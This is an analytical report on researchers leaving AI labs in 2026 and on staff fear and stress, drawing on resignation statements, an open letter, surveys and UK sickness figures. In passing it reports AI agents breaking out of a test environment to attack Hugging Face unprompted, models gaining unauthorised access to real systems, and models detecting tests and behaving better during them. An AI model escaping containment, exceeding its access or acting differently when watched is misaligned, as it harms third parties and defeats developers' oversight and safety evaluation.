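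Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, gave a much clearer reason when she resigned the same week in a guest essay for The New York Times. She cited "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. CNN (2026) quoted her warning that the technology could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet had the tools to understand or prevent. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reported that the essay's title compared OpenAI's mistakes with Facebook's. A company that sells advertising earns more when people use its product for longer and when it knows more about them. People confide in chatbots, so OpenAI would have both a motive to influence them and the information to do it.

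A person can object to all of this without believing that AI might kill anyone. News outlets still reported Hitzig's resignation alongside Sharma's as a warning about safety. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior departures that week from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It said the departures had ethical concerns in common, though the exact reasons varied.

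KFGO listed three "alarm bells" at OpenAI that week, of which only Hitzig's was a resignation. Another came from a safety executive whom OpenAI had dismissed. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The third was Hieu Pham's post about the existential threat of AI. KFGO read it as an allusion to widespread job loss, so "existential" may not have meant extinction. Some of the unease at Anthropic that month was also about jobs. According to Futurism, one employee wrote in an internal survey that it felt like coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job".

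### The attack on Hugging Face

Several of the people who left later in the year pointed to a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Citing METR's investigation of the attack, published on 26 August, Benton wrote that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

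Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, pointed out in September that nobody had asked the models to do this. AISI's incident at the end of July was similar, except that its agents did not have to break out.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the incidents "spooked the industry", including many researchers inside the labs. People who feared a loss of control had until then relied mainly on forecasts and artificial tests, but they could now point to agents that had harmed a real company without being told to. The pauses may not have reassured them much, since OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

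Coxon called the attack a warning shot that had made agreements between American labs to slow down more viable. Benton expected much worse to follow if the industry did not put more into safety, and he thought Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly by luck. Neither was working at OpenAI in July, and outsiders could also read about much of what happened there. An attack on one company is also far less severe than the extinction of humanity.

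### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had studied mathematics and done pretraining research at OpenAI from 2023 until he moved to Anthropic in May 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement in full. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

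Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different failings. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He wanted researchers to demand different conditions rather than keep their heads down, and thought that avoiding a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He described himself as optimistic about the chances of coordination.

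He told NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that he became concerned after seeing first-hand how fast the systems were improving. According to the Huxiu essay, he told New York magazine that the job had at first felt much like any other mathematical research, and that he had thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. By the time he left, he had seen what Anthropic expected of its next models. He thought the one it was about to train might truly frighten him, and that if it didn't, the one after certainly would.

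Coxon feared that people would no longer have a role in the research. Researchers still had to give the AI ideas, direct it and watch it closely. He expected that a later generation of AI might have ideas as good as theirs, and that a person might then only need to tell it to do good research and leave it running. This is recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, which AISI's directors considered highly uncertain.

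Coxon was afraid, but he decided to leave only after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. Some of those involved no longer expected governments to regulate in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had assumed that all of society would take superintelligence seriously as it approached. He concluded that he did not want to take part, that he should resign and that he would probably tell people why. He had no idea what to do after that. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon was leaving the industry.

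#### What he gave up

Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares became his to keep. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff must work there for six months before their shares start to vest, and Coxon had worked there for four. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The value of his shares is not public, but it may have been large, since Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

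However, he kept his equity in OpenAI, one of the two companies he accused, and would probably lose money if governments took his advice. Mills contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

Coxon's sacrifice makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote. It is weaker evidence about his state of mind, because someone who found the job unbearable would also have left without waiting two more months.

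#### What he had seen

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that in the future a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. This is consistent with his statement that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, if he meant that joining the race at all was irresponsible. But readers of the original post could easily have assumed that he had witnessed specific misconduct.

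He came closest to giving evidence from his own work when he said that models "know when they're being tested", which he called a daily fact of working with them. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, so its developers could approve an unsafe model.

Axios, which published Mills's article, called Coxon a whistleblower, but the word does not really fit. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was not revealing non-public information and that his post was about broad ideas, "not specific company wrongdoing". Gizmodo reported that Coxon acknowledged he was giving away no secrets about what industry leaders believe. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day. A separate Fortune article (2026) attributed the response to reach and political timing, and said more senior people had made much the same argument at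 least four times since 2023.

Coxon was open about being afraid, but the accounts do not describe him as ill, sleepless or exhausted. He told New York magazine that staying in a lab can help people cope with powerlessness, because they can watch the next model being trained and feel involved, which seems a little safer. If he is right, fear keeps some people in their jobs, and the number of resignations is a poor guide to how many staff are frightened.

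### Joe Benton and Josh Engels

Joe Benton had already left Anthropic at the end of August, before Coxon resigned. He had meant to write about the decision at some point, but Coxon's post made him want to say more right away. Zarkesh also left around the end of August and wrote nothing publicly for three months. Some of the resignations announced in the second week of September had therefore happened earlier.

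Benton made the strongest statement about emotion in any of these accounts. "Many of the colleagues I had at Anthropic are terrified", he wrote, by the risks of what they are building. This is the best support from a named insider for the report that company researchers were under strain, but it is limited evidence. "Many" could mean ten people or several hundred, and Benton probably knew more worried people than a typical employee did because he led a safety team. "Terrified" might describe someone who cannot sleep, or someone who thinks disaster is highly probable but sleeps well. The one colleague he named, Evan Hubinger, had worked on the problem for almost a decade and was still at Anthropic.

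He did not describe his own feelings in that way. Most of his essay is about policy. He wrote that even holding AI progress to its present pace could be a win, since the companies aim to go much faster. He was optimistic that engineers could build the technical means to do this, but he saw a lack of political will and of protection from competition law, since companies that agreed to slow down could face antitrust claims. He also wanted companies to disclose how quickly their models were gaining abilities, report near misses as well as accidents, and let independent assessors check that they followed their own safety rules.

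He chose METR because outsiders cannot see frontier AI development, and he warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He did not mention what pay or shares he had given up, or how long he had worked at Anthropic.

Josh Engels, who worked on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, also chose METR. He warned that AI could do "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). Immense harm could still fall far short of extinction. He and Benton planned to investigate cases in which AI systems depart from people's instructions or intentions, and both called for companies to be more open about such incidents, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). The need for that work was obvious after the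 attack on Hugging Face. The coverage of Engels is almost entirely about AI and contains little about how the job had affected him.

### David Robinson and the New York magazine interviews

David Robinson published an account of his resignation from OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years, according to the Huxiu essay. He led work on the preparedness framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 frontier releases.

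Robinson objected to a culture of constant sprinting, in which people trusted that they could fix problems after they appeared. Software companies often work this way because a bad release does limited damage and they can withdraw or repair it. He argued that failures might become too harmful for this approach as models grew more powerful. He wanted frontier labs to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where an occasional human mistake does not lead to disaster. But he and his colleagues were so busy with successive releases that they hardly had time to consider fundamental changes.

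Among company staff, Robinson's account was closest to what the Financial Times' sources said about AISI. His complaint was about both overwork and danger, because people who are rushed make mistakes and have no time to redesign the system that keeps them rushed. Three and a half years of that could wear someone out, but the summary of his essay criticises the pace for making accidents more likely, not for damaging his health.

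The Huxiu essay also names five of the eight former employees whom New York magazine interviewed: Coxon, Kokotajlo, Jeff Wu, Pamela Mishkin and Miles Brundage. Kokotajlo and Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, so the interviews were not limited to people who resigned in 2026.

Wu spent six years at OpenAI, partly on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He thought OpenAI justified the race by emphasising the benefits of AI, which gave it a reason to play down the most extreme risks. In his view, Anthropic emphasised the risks and needed to believe that its competitors were evil. It saw OpenAI and China as irresponsible, so it felt it had to push ahead itself. Coxon made a similar complaint to Mills about what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China.

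Kokotajlo called the underlying reasoning a moral debt. A company gathers power now and promises to do good with it later, for example by pressing for sound regulation. But it gathers that power by advancing the technology it considers dangerous, and it can keep delaying the good it promised as long as competitors keep advancing too. He had tried to change OpenAI from inside, but he said its leaders were good at listening to everyone and agreeing with them, and then did nothing.

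Mishkin and Brundage gave more practical reasons. Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, expected a painful transition as people lost their jobs and wanted to make it easier. She thought debates about AI safety focused on either present harms such as bias or the distant possibility of extinction, and neglected the economic shocks in between. Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, went on to found AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit AI companies, because he did not think they should audit themselves.

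Interviewees also described strain that began when people left. One compared quitting a lab to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo remembered a researcher telling him that he was nothing now and asking who would protect him. People who resign lose pay, colleagues, status, computing power and early knowledge of what the companies are building. Someone who seems distressed a month after resigning may be suffering from the departure rather than from the job. OpenAI had made signing a promise not to criticise the company a condition of Kokotajlo keeping his shares. He refused to sign, but kept the shares in the end.

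### Shaya Zarkesh

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research how to train models to use computers, and rose to lead a team that built internal tools for researchers. Zarkesh quit around late August 2026 but did not publish an explanation until 26 November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh attributes the decision partly to a loss of confidence "that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

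Zarkesh believed that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cared immensely about the world. But employees who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so find it easier to justify compromises on safety that help it stay there. Zarkesh was "gradually disturbed" by how reluctant Anthropic seemed to make any decision that might cause it to fall behind.

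According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research that made models more capable. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Coxon saw no compromise on safety in his four months there, but a change of this kind takes years, so he was not there long enough to see it.

The letter is a less reliable guide to what Zarkesh was thinking in August, because Zarkesh wrote it three months after resigning. Zarkesh spent those months in hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, which changed Zarkesh's view of the situation more than expected. Some of the reservations behind the resignation grew stronger during that time, so the letter may honestly give reasons that mattered less in August.

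### Why the seven left

Most of the seven gave more than one reason, so sorting them takes some judgement. A dash in the table means the reason does not appear in the person's reported statements.

| Person | Fear of catastrophe | Distrust of leaders' decisions | More useful work elsewhere | Personal toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | One worry among several | Hinted at | Poetry, perhaps | Unease about values |
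| Hitzig | — | Main reason | — | — |
| Coxon | Main reason | Yes, over the race | — | Frightened of coming models |
| Benton | Main reason | Yes, across the industry | Main reason | Colleagues' terror, not his own |
| Engels | Main reason | — | Main reason | — |
| Robinson | Yes | Main reason | — | Constant rush |
| Zarkesh | In the background | Main reason | — | "Gradually disturbed" |

None of the seven fits the claim that people quit because of the "mental toll" if the phrase means that the work had made them ill or too exhausted to continue. Coxon fits if it also covers being frightened by one's own work, since that fear was one of his reasons for leaving. On the loosest reading, Sharma might also count because of his unease over values, and Robinson because of the relentless pace, but the other four would not.

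According to other outlets, the Financial Times reported that researchers had left over their concerns. That claim is well supported. Of the five who had spoken by 22 September, Coxon, Benton and Engels cited the dangers of advanced AI, and Hitzig had a different ethical objection. But readers who saw "mental toll" in the headline and resignations in the article could easily have assumed that distress had caused the resignations.

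Distrust appears in more of the accounts than distress. Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh all lost confidence that their employer, or society, would respond properly to the danger. Fear may have made that loss matter more, though people can also lose confidence in an employer calmly.

### Reasons people may not give in public

The researchers did not mention illness in these accounts, but that is only weak evidence that it played no part. Few people want future employers to read about their depression. A researcher who hopes to change public policy has another reason to leave it out, because opponents could dismiss the warning as a symptom of illness.

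The people who publish explanations are also unusual. Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh each had an argument they wanted others to hear and the energy to make it. Someone who left because they could no longer face the work would probably have less energy and less desire to argue in public. Journalists then choose which public departures to cover, and a prediction of human extinction makes a much better story than a quiet resignation on medical advice.

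Also missing are more ordinary reasons for leaving, such as disliking a manager, wanting to live near parents or having a better offer. Such reasons could explain the timing of the resignations without making the warnings about AI insincere. Little is known about the money involved, since Coxon is the only one of the seven whose forgone shares were reported in detail. Some may also have signed agreements that limit what they can say about a former employer.

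Seven accounts also don't show how common such resignations are. Zarkesh wrote that not many people leave Anthropic, and the three companies together employ thousands. Some of those who left may have had the same worries but kept them private, as Zarkesh did for three months after resigning, until late November. During that time, the resignation would have looked to most outsiders like an ordinary change of job.

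## What staff who stayed said: posts, letters and surveys

People who resign are a small and unusual part of the workforce. Those who stay have reason to be cautious because they depend on the companies for pay and often for shares they do not yet fully own. Even so, more than 1,300 employees signed a public letter in the summer of 2026, and some lab staff wrote far more bluntly after Coxon resigned in September.

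### The July letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026).

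The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which gave them a recent reason for concern.

Outsiders disagreed about how the signatories felt. David Krueger, who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that many probably felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that many lab employees were "terrified of what might happen next". The letter describes risks and makes a request, so signing it doesn't show how someone felt.

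Signing was also fairly safe at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it himself. Signatories at Meta took more of a risk. Meta's chief scientist signed, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

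Some critics doubted that the letter was sincere. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop". Others suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Both objections apply more to the executives who signed than to ordinary engineers, who cannot stop a training run and gain much less from weaker competition.

### Who signed, and what share they were

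*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the public list of signatories from the day the letter appeared. It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave a name and 267 were anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 were from Microsoft, Amazon, smaller AI companies such as Thinking Machines and Mistral, and, in one case, the research group EleutherAI. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

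The organisers described the signatories as employees of frontier AI companies but did not restrict the letter to researchers. The signatories include recruiters, an account executive, a content producer and a consultant. AISI is not a company, so the letter is not evidence about its staff.

It is unclear how the organisers checked that signatories worked where they said they did. The organisers knew who some of them were. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name, and that the organisers had decided it would be "cooler" to list him as roon. Verification matters most for the anonymous signatories, almost a quarter of the first day's total, because readers cannot check them.

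Andrew Trask worked out what share of each company's staff had signed the letter by the evening of 28 July, and thezvi reproduced the figures. Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for each company's name and took employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
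| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The counts of employees and signatories are both approximate. A search of the page may count someone twice if they also left a comment, though Trask's totals may exceed akrolsmir's only because he counted later in the day. LinkedIn's totals depend on people updating their profiles, so they can include former staff and miss those without a profile. The Google figure is the least reliable because its employee count appears to cover only DeepMind, while some signatories worked elsewhere in Google, including its cloud business. The true share at DeepMind was therefore probably below 1.9%.

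More people signed over the following days, but even if all 1,324 had worked at these three companies, they would have made up only about 5% of the staff. The share among researchers was probably much higher, because the companies also employ thousands of people in sales, recruitment and other jobs. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed.

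Employees who did not sign the letter may still have agreed with its request. Some may never have heard of the letter, and others may have found it too weak or disliked petitions. The 4% figure is therefore the minimum share of employees who agreed with the request, not an estimate of how many were frightened.

At least three of the signatories (Coxon, Engels and Robinson) resigned within about two months. They had supported a moderate public request while still employed, so other signatories could have been content to stay or about to leave.

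### What the signatories wrote

By the end of the first day, 70 signatories had added comments, all in a personal capacity. The comments are more revealing than the signatures because people chose their own words. Most are about policy. Many signatories say they worry about a particular outcome, but only three say they are frightened by the situation as a whole.

David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic was "personally quite scared of the pace of progress", which was much faster than he had expected even a year earlier. An anonymous Anthropic employee was terrified that society was unprepared. The employee said politicians still suspected the capabilities were marketing, while people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond their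 control in two years or four.

A few comments suggest moral distress. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now "kind of" wished it were harder. Even if he was making light of it, the remark suggests he is uneasy about his work succeeding.

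Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, came closest to echoing the complaint about overwork at AISI. He wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months", and expected them eventually to face problems that needed more time. But he gave this as a reason for being able to slow down, and did not say the pace was wearing anyone out.

Other signatories were calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the present pace was dangerous yet, but thought it could become so. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes were good. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy was proud to have signed, and opposed stopping because "there are a thousand beautiful futures waiting for us".

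Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the same kind of work that Coxon and Clyde did. He described how AI models were taking over more of his team's work each month, and concluded that it seemed "prudent" to be able to slow down. The three had similar jobs and so had seen similar progress, but one resigned, one was afraid, and Joseph calmly recommended a precaution. Either they judged the danger differently or they agreed about it and reacted differently.

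None of the 70 mentioned illness, exhaustion or time off, but their employers could read every word.

### Replies to Coxon in September

Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, published his doubts a few hours before Coxon's post. He was not reacting to Coxon's resignation, which had not happened yet. "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", he wrote, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He said he wasn't sure, and that it would be good to know what a successful pace would look like. Clark expressed a new doubt about the industry, but no personal distress.

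Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within an hour and a half. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% in the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger is well placed to know whether such a plan exists, because finding one is part of his job, but he is less able to know how many of his colleagues share his belief about the danger.

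Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, said he was speaking for himself. Like Benton, he blamed competition for keeping the companies building, and he added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reported. If he is right, junior staff may worry less about extinction than senior staff but be under more strain. Senior staff usually have more control over their work and more money to fall back on, and either could make the fear easier to live with.

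Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that Coxon's view was "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but he called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, promised readers that he and his colleagues were scared and that this was not marketing. He wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving.

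Thomas's offer was a smaller sacrifice than Coxon's decision, since nobody can accept the offer. But he told the public, under his own name, that his employer's technology might kill them. Marks and Wang said they were writing in a personal capacity. The quoted posts by Clark, Hubinger, Wolfe and Thomas do not include such a statement, though they too read as personal opinions.

These posts show that some people still working at Anthropic and OpenAI were afraid. They show less about Google DeepMind, because the DeepMind researcher on Zeteo's list, Alex Turner, had left in June, and Wang, who had also worked there, had since moved. The list is also a collection of warnings, so it could not include a colleague who thought Coxon was wrong.

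Contented employees had little reason to speak up that week. Those who thought the risk was small might have looked callous or self-interested for saying so, and those who enjoyed their jobs would not have made news. Some of the sharpest public disagreement came from the heads of other companies, who can say little about morale at a frontier lab. Jensen Huang of Nvidia reportedly dismissed Coxon's warnings entirely. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air conditioning technician about climate change, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

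#### What staff told CNN

CNN reported on 16 September that dozens of people in the industry had publicly supported Coxon. One person at a leading AI company told CNN that fear of what AI could do to humanity kept them up at night, according to extracts on Slashdot.

This is the clearest statement from a current employee that fear of AI had affected them physically, if the employee meant it literally. It may have been a figure of speech, since Jade Leung used the same phrase at AISI about the pace of technology. Even if it was literal, it describes one anonymous person who was losing sleep but still going to work.

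A researcher who had recently left another company told CNN that people often discussed these dangers at parties in Silicon Valley, and that most would say there was "some chance of it killing everyone". That majority would include both Hubinger and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand. The researcher's friends may also have been more worried than the average employee, since people choose whom they go to parties with.

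Staff also told CNN that they spoke out when they did because they expected to lose bargaining power as AI improved. A company that can replace its researchers with models has less need to listen to them. These staff feared becoming dispensable as well as catastrophe, and either fear could cause stress. A rise in public warnings might therefore reflect a sense that time was running out to be heard, as well as greater fear.

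Coxon, who said he resigned partly because of "a feeling of hopelessness about the future", told the BBC that some of his former colleagues were quietly making back-up plans and thinking of buying property in the countryside in case society became unstable. Buying property would be stronger evidence of fear than writing a post, but they were only considering it, and the account is second-hand.

### The 82% survey

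In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a survey that Movchan Agency had run and published on its blog. According to the survey, 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once.

The headline refers to safety, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns. An engineer who said nothing when a manager exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy would count towards the 82%, even if the chatbot was harmless. The share who had kept quiet about safety specifically could be much smaller.

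It is unclear who paid for the survey, how many people answered, how the agency found them and whom it counted as an AI worker. The respondents could be researchers at frontier labs, people who add chatbots to shopping websites, or a mixture. When asked why they had stayed silent, 42% said they feared being blacklisted by the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity. Lab staff might well give these answers, but so might staff at any technology start-up that pays partly in shares.

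The survey also found that 72% would support a memorandum to pause AI capability, whereas about 4% of lab staff signed a milder request in July. Both figures could be right, because answering a survey takes less effort and carries less risk than signing a public letter. But the gap is another reason not to assume that the survey reflects the views of staff at the frontier labs.

If the finding holds at the labs, public statements understate how many staff have concerns. The finding would still not show how many were under strain, since a person can have a doubt in a meeting, not mention it, and soon forget it.

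### Other surveys, and burnout

In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant concerns about safety among workers at leading AI companies. One of the report's co-authors called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". Some of the alarm in September 2026 was therefore at least two years old, although the people and the reasons may have changed.

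Lab staff may also be more worried about catastrophe than AI researchers in general. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers by topic and found that most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%. It is unclear how many of them worked at frontier labs, and someone who named misuse as their main concern could still think there is a serious chance of extinction.

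None of these letters and surveys measured anxiety, burnout or wellbeing. To do that, researchers would need to give a standard questionnaire to everyone at a lab or at AISI, including people on leave, and compare the answers with those of staff in similar jobs elsewhere. They would also need to report how many people replied. If only a fifth did, the most distressed might be over-represented because they had something to report, or missing because they were too tired to reply.

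Some AI engineers have said they are burned out and blamed their managers. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Engineers Say They’re Burning Out* summarises CNBC's interviews with engineers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The engineers said they were under immense pressure to build new products, which their employers often shelved just before they were finished. One Amazon engineer was given an urgent project on a Friday night, due at 6 a.m. on Monday, and abandoned his out-of-town guests to work on it.

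These engineers built products for large technology companies, and their jobs may have little in common with research at Anthropic or testing at AISI. But they were burning out without any apparent fear of superintelligence. Frontier labs also work fast, so some of their staff, including those who sincerely fear AI, could be exhausted for the same ordinary reasons.

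## What staffing and sickness figures can show

Some of AISI's staff would probably suffer from work-related stress in any year, even if nobody there feared AI. The Financial Times reported that several had taken leave because of such stress. To tell whether that is unusual, we would need to know how many took leave, how many work at AISI, and how often people elsewhere take leave for the same reason. The number who took leave is missing, but official statistics give a rough idea of how large it would have to be to stand out.

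### How common work-related stress is

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, estimated that 891,000 workers suffered from work-related stress, depression or anxiety in the year to March 2026, down from 964,000 the year before (Ingham, 2026, *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*). The earlier figure was 2.77% of workers, according to Employee Benefits. If the workforce has stayed about the same size, the newer figure is about 2.6%.

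The rate is higher in government. HSE's *Public administration and defence; compulsory social security statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) put it at 3.5% for that sector and 2.0% for all industries, averaged over the three years to March 2025. But the sector includes the police, courts and immigration service, whose staff may face violence or distressed members of the public, so 3.5% may be too high an estimate for a research institute.

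HSE takes these figures from a household survey that asks people about conditions they think their work caused or made worse. The survey would count both an evaluator who blamed deadlines and one who blamed fear of AI. The figures can help show whether AISI has more cases than other employers, but not why.

### Suffering from stress and being absent

Many people with stress keep working. HSE's figure of 20.4 days off per case is the 18.2 million days lost divided by all 891,000 sufferers, including any who took no time off. It doesn't show that a typical sufferer misses four weeks, because a few long absences can raise the average. One person away for five months can account for as many days as five people who are each away for a month.

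The Financial Times described people who took leave or had counselling, but others at AISI probably felt ill too. If three people were absent, others may have been unwell but kept working. Comparing the number of AISI staff who were absent with HSE's figures for people who were ill could therefore make the institute look healthier than it was.

The civil service records sickness absence, but its headline figures count days lost rather than people absent. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service sickness absence, 2025* (2025) reports that civil servants lost an average of 8.2 working days each in the year to March 2025, though just under half took no sick leave. Mental ill-health accounted for 2.9 of the 8.2 days. That category includes stress, but also conditions such as schizophrenia that may have nothing to do with work.

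DSIT, the department that ran AISI at the time, lost only 5.3 days per person to sickness. If mental ill-health caused the usual share of those days, 100 DSIT staff would have lost about 190 days to it in a year. That could mean nine people off for a month each, or two people off for more than four months each.

Absences for mental ill-health tend to be few but long. They made up 8.9% of sickness absences among UK workers in 2025, according to Health & Protection's *Sickness absence far above pre-pandemic level at 150 million days*, but they accounted for more than a third of the days the civil service lost to sickness. The two figures cover different groups of workers, but the gap is so wide that the length of the absences probably explains much of it.

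AISI's staff are mostly well-paid specialists in London, and civil servants like them take less sick leave than average. Staff in the most senior grades lost 2.7 days each to sickness on average, compared with 11.5 in the most junior grades, and staff in London lost 6.5. These figures suggest AISI should normally have fewer absences than most of government, though HSE's figures for public administration suggest it should also have more stress than most employers.

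### How many cases would be surprising

The New York Times put AISI's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026. At the national rate of 2.6%, two or three of them would have work-related stress, depression or anxiety in an ordinary year.

The number of cases would vary by chance from year to year. If each person had the same chance of being a case, and one person's illness did not affect another's, AISI would have no cases in about one year in 14, and five or fewer in about 95% of years. Six or more would be surprising if that means chance produces such a result in fewer than one year in 20, a threshold that is common in statistics but arbitrary.

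The answer depends on which rate is used for comparison. HSE estimated 1,180 new cases per 100,000 workers in the year to March 2025. This is a better comparison than the national rate or the rate for public administration if all the AISI staff who fell ill did so within the past year.

| Ordinary yearly rate | Expected cases among 100 staff | Chance of three or more | Cases needed for a surprise |
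|---|---|---|---|
| New cases only, 1.2% | 1.2 | 12% | 4 |
| All cases, national rate, 2.6% | 2.6 | 48% | 6 |
| All cases, public administration, 3.5% | 3.5 | 68% | 8 |

Three cases would not be surprising at any of these rates, four to seven would be surprising at some of them, and eight would be surprising at all of them. "Several" or "multiple" staff could mean any of these numbers.

All three rates include sufferers who take no leave, so the rate for people who take leave must be lower. If half of sufferers took leave, the national rate would fall to 1.3%, and four absences would be enough to be surprising. The actual share might be larger or smaller.

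The number of cases that would be surprising also depends on the institute's size and the period covered. If the institute had 150 people, eight cases, rather than six, would be surprising at the national rate. If the newspaper's sources were describing new cases over two years, the threshold among 100 staff would rise from four to six. But if three people had fallen ill in the same month, chance would be a very poor explanation, because at the ordinary rate of new cases that would happen less than once in 5,000 months.

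A surprisingly high number of cases at one workplace can still be due to chance, because there are many workplaces. If 1,000 offices of 100 people all had the national rate, about 46 would have six or more cases in a given year. Journalists are more likely to hear about those 46 than about the rest. That matters less for AISI, which journalists were already watching because of its work.

Even figures clearly above normal would not identify the cause. Normal figures would not rule out AI as a cause either, since if three people fell ill, all three might have done so because of what they saw in test results.

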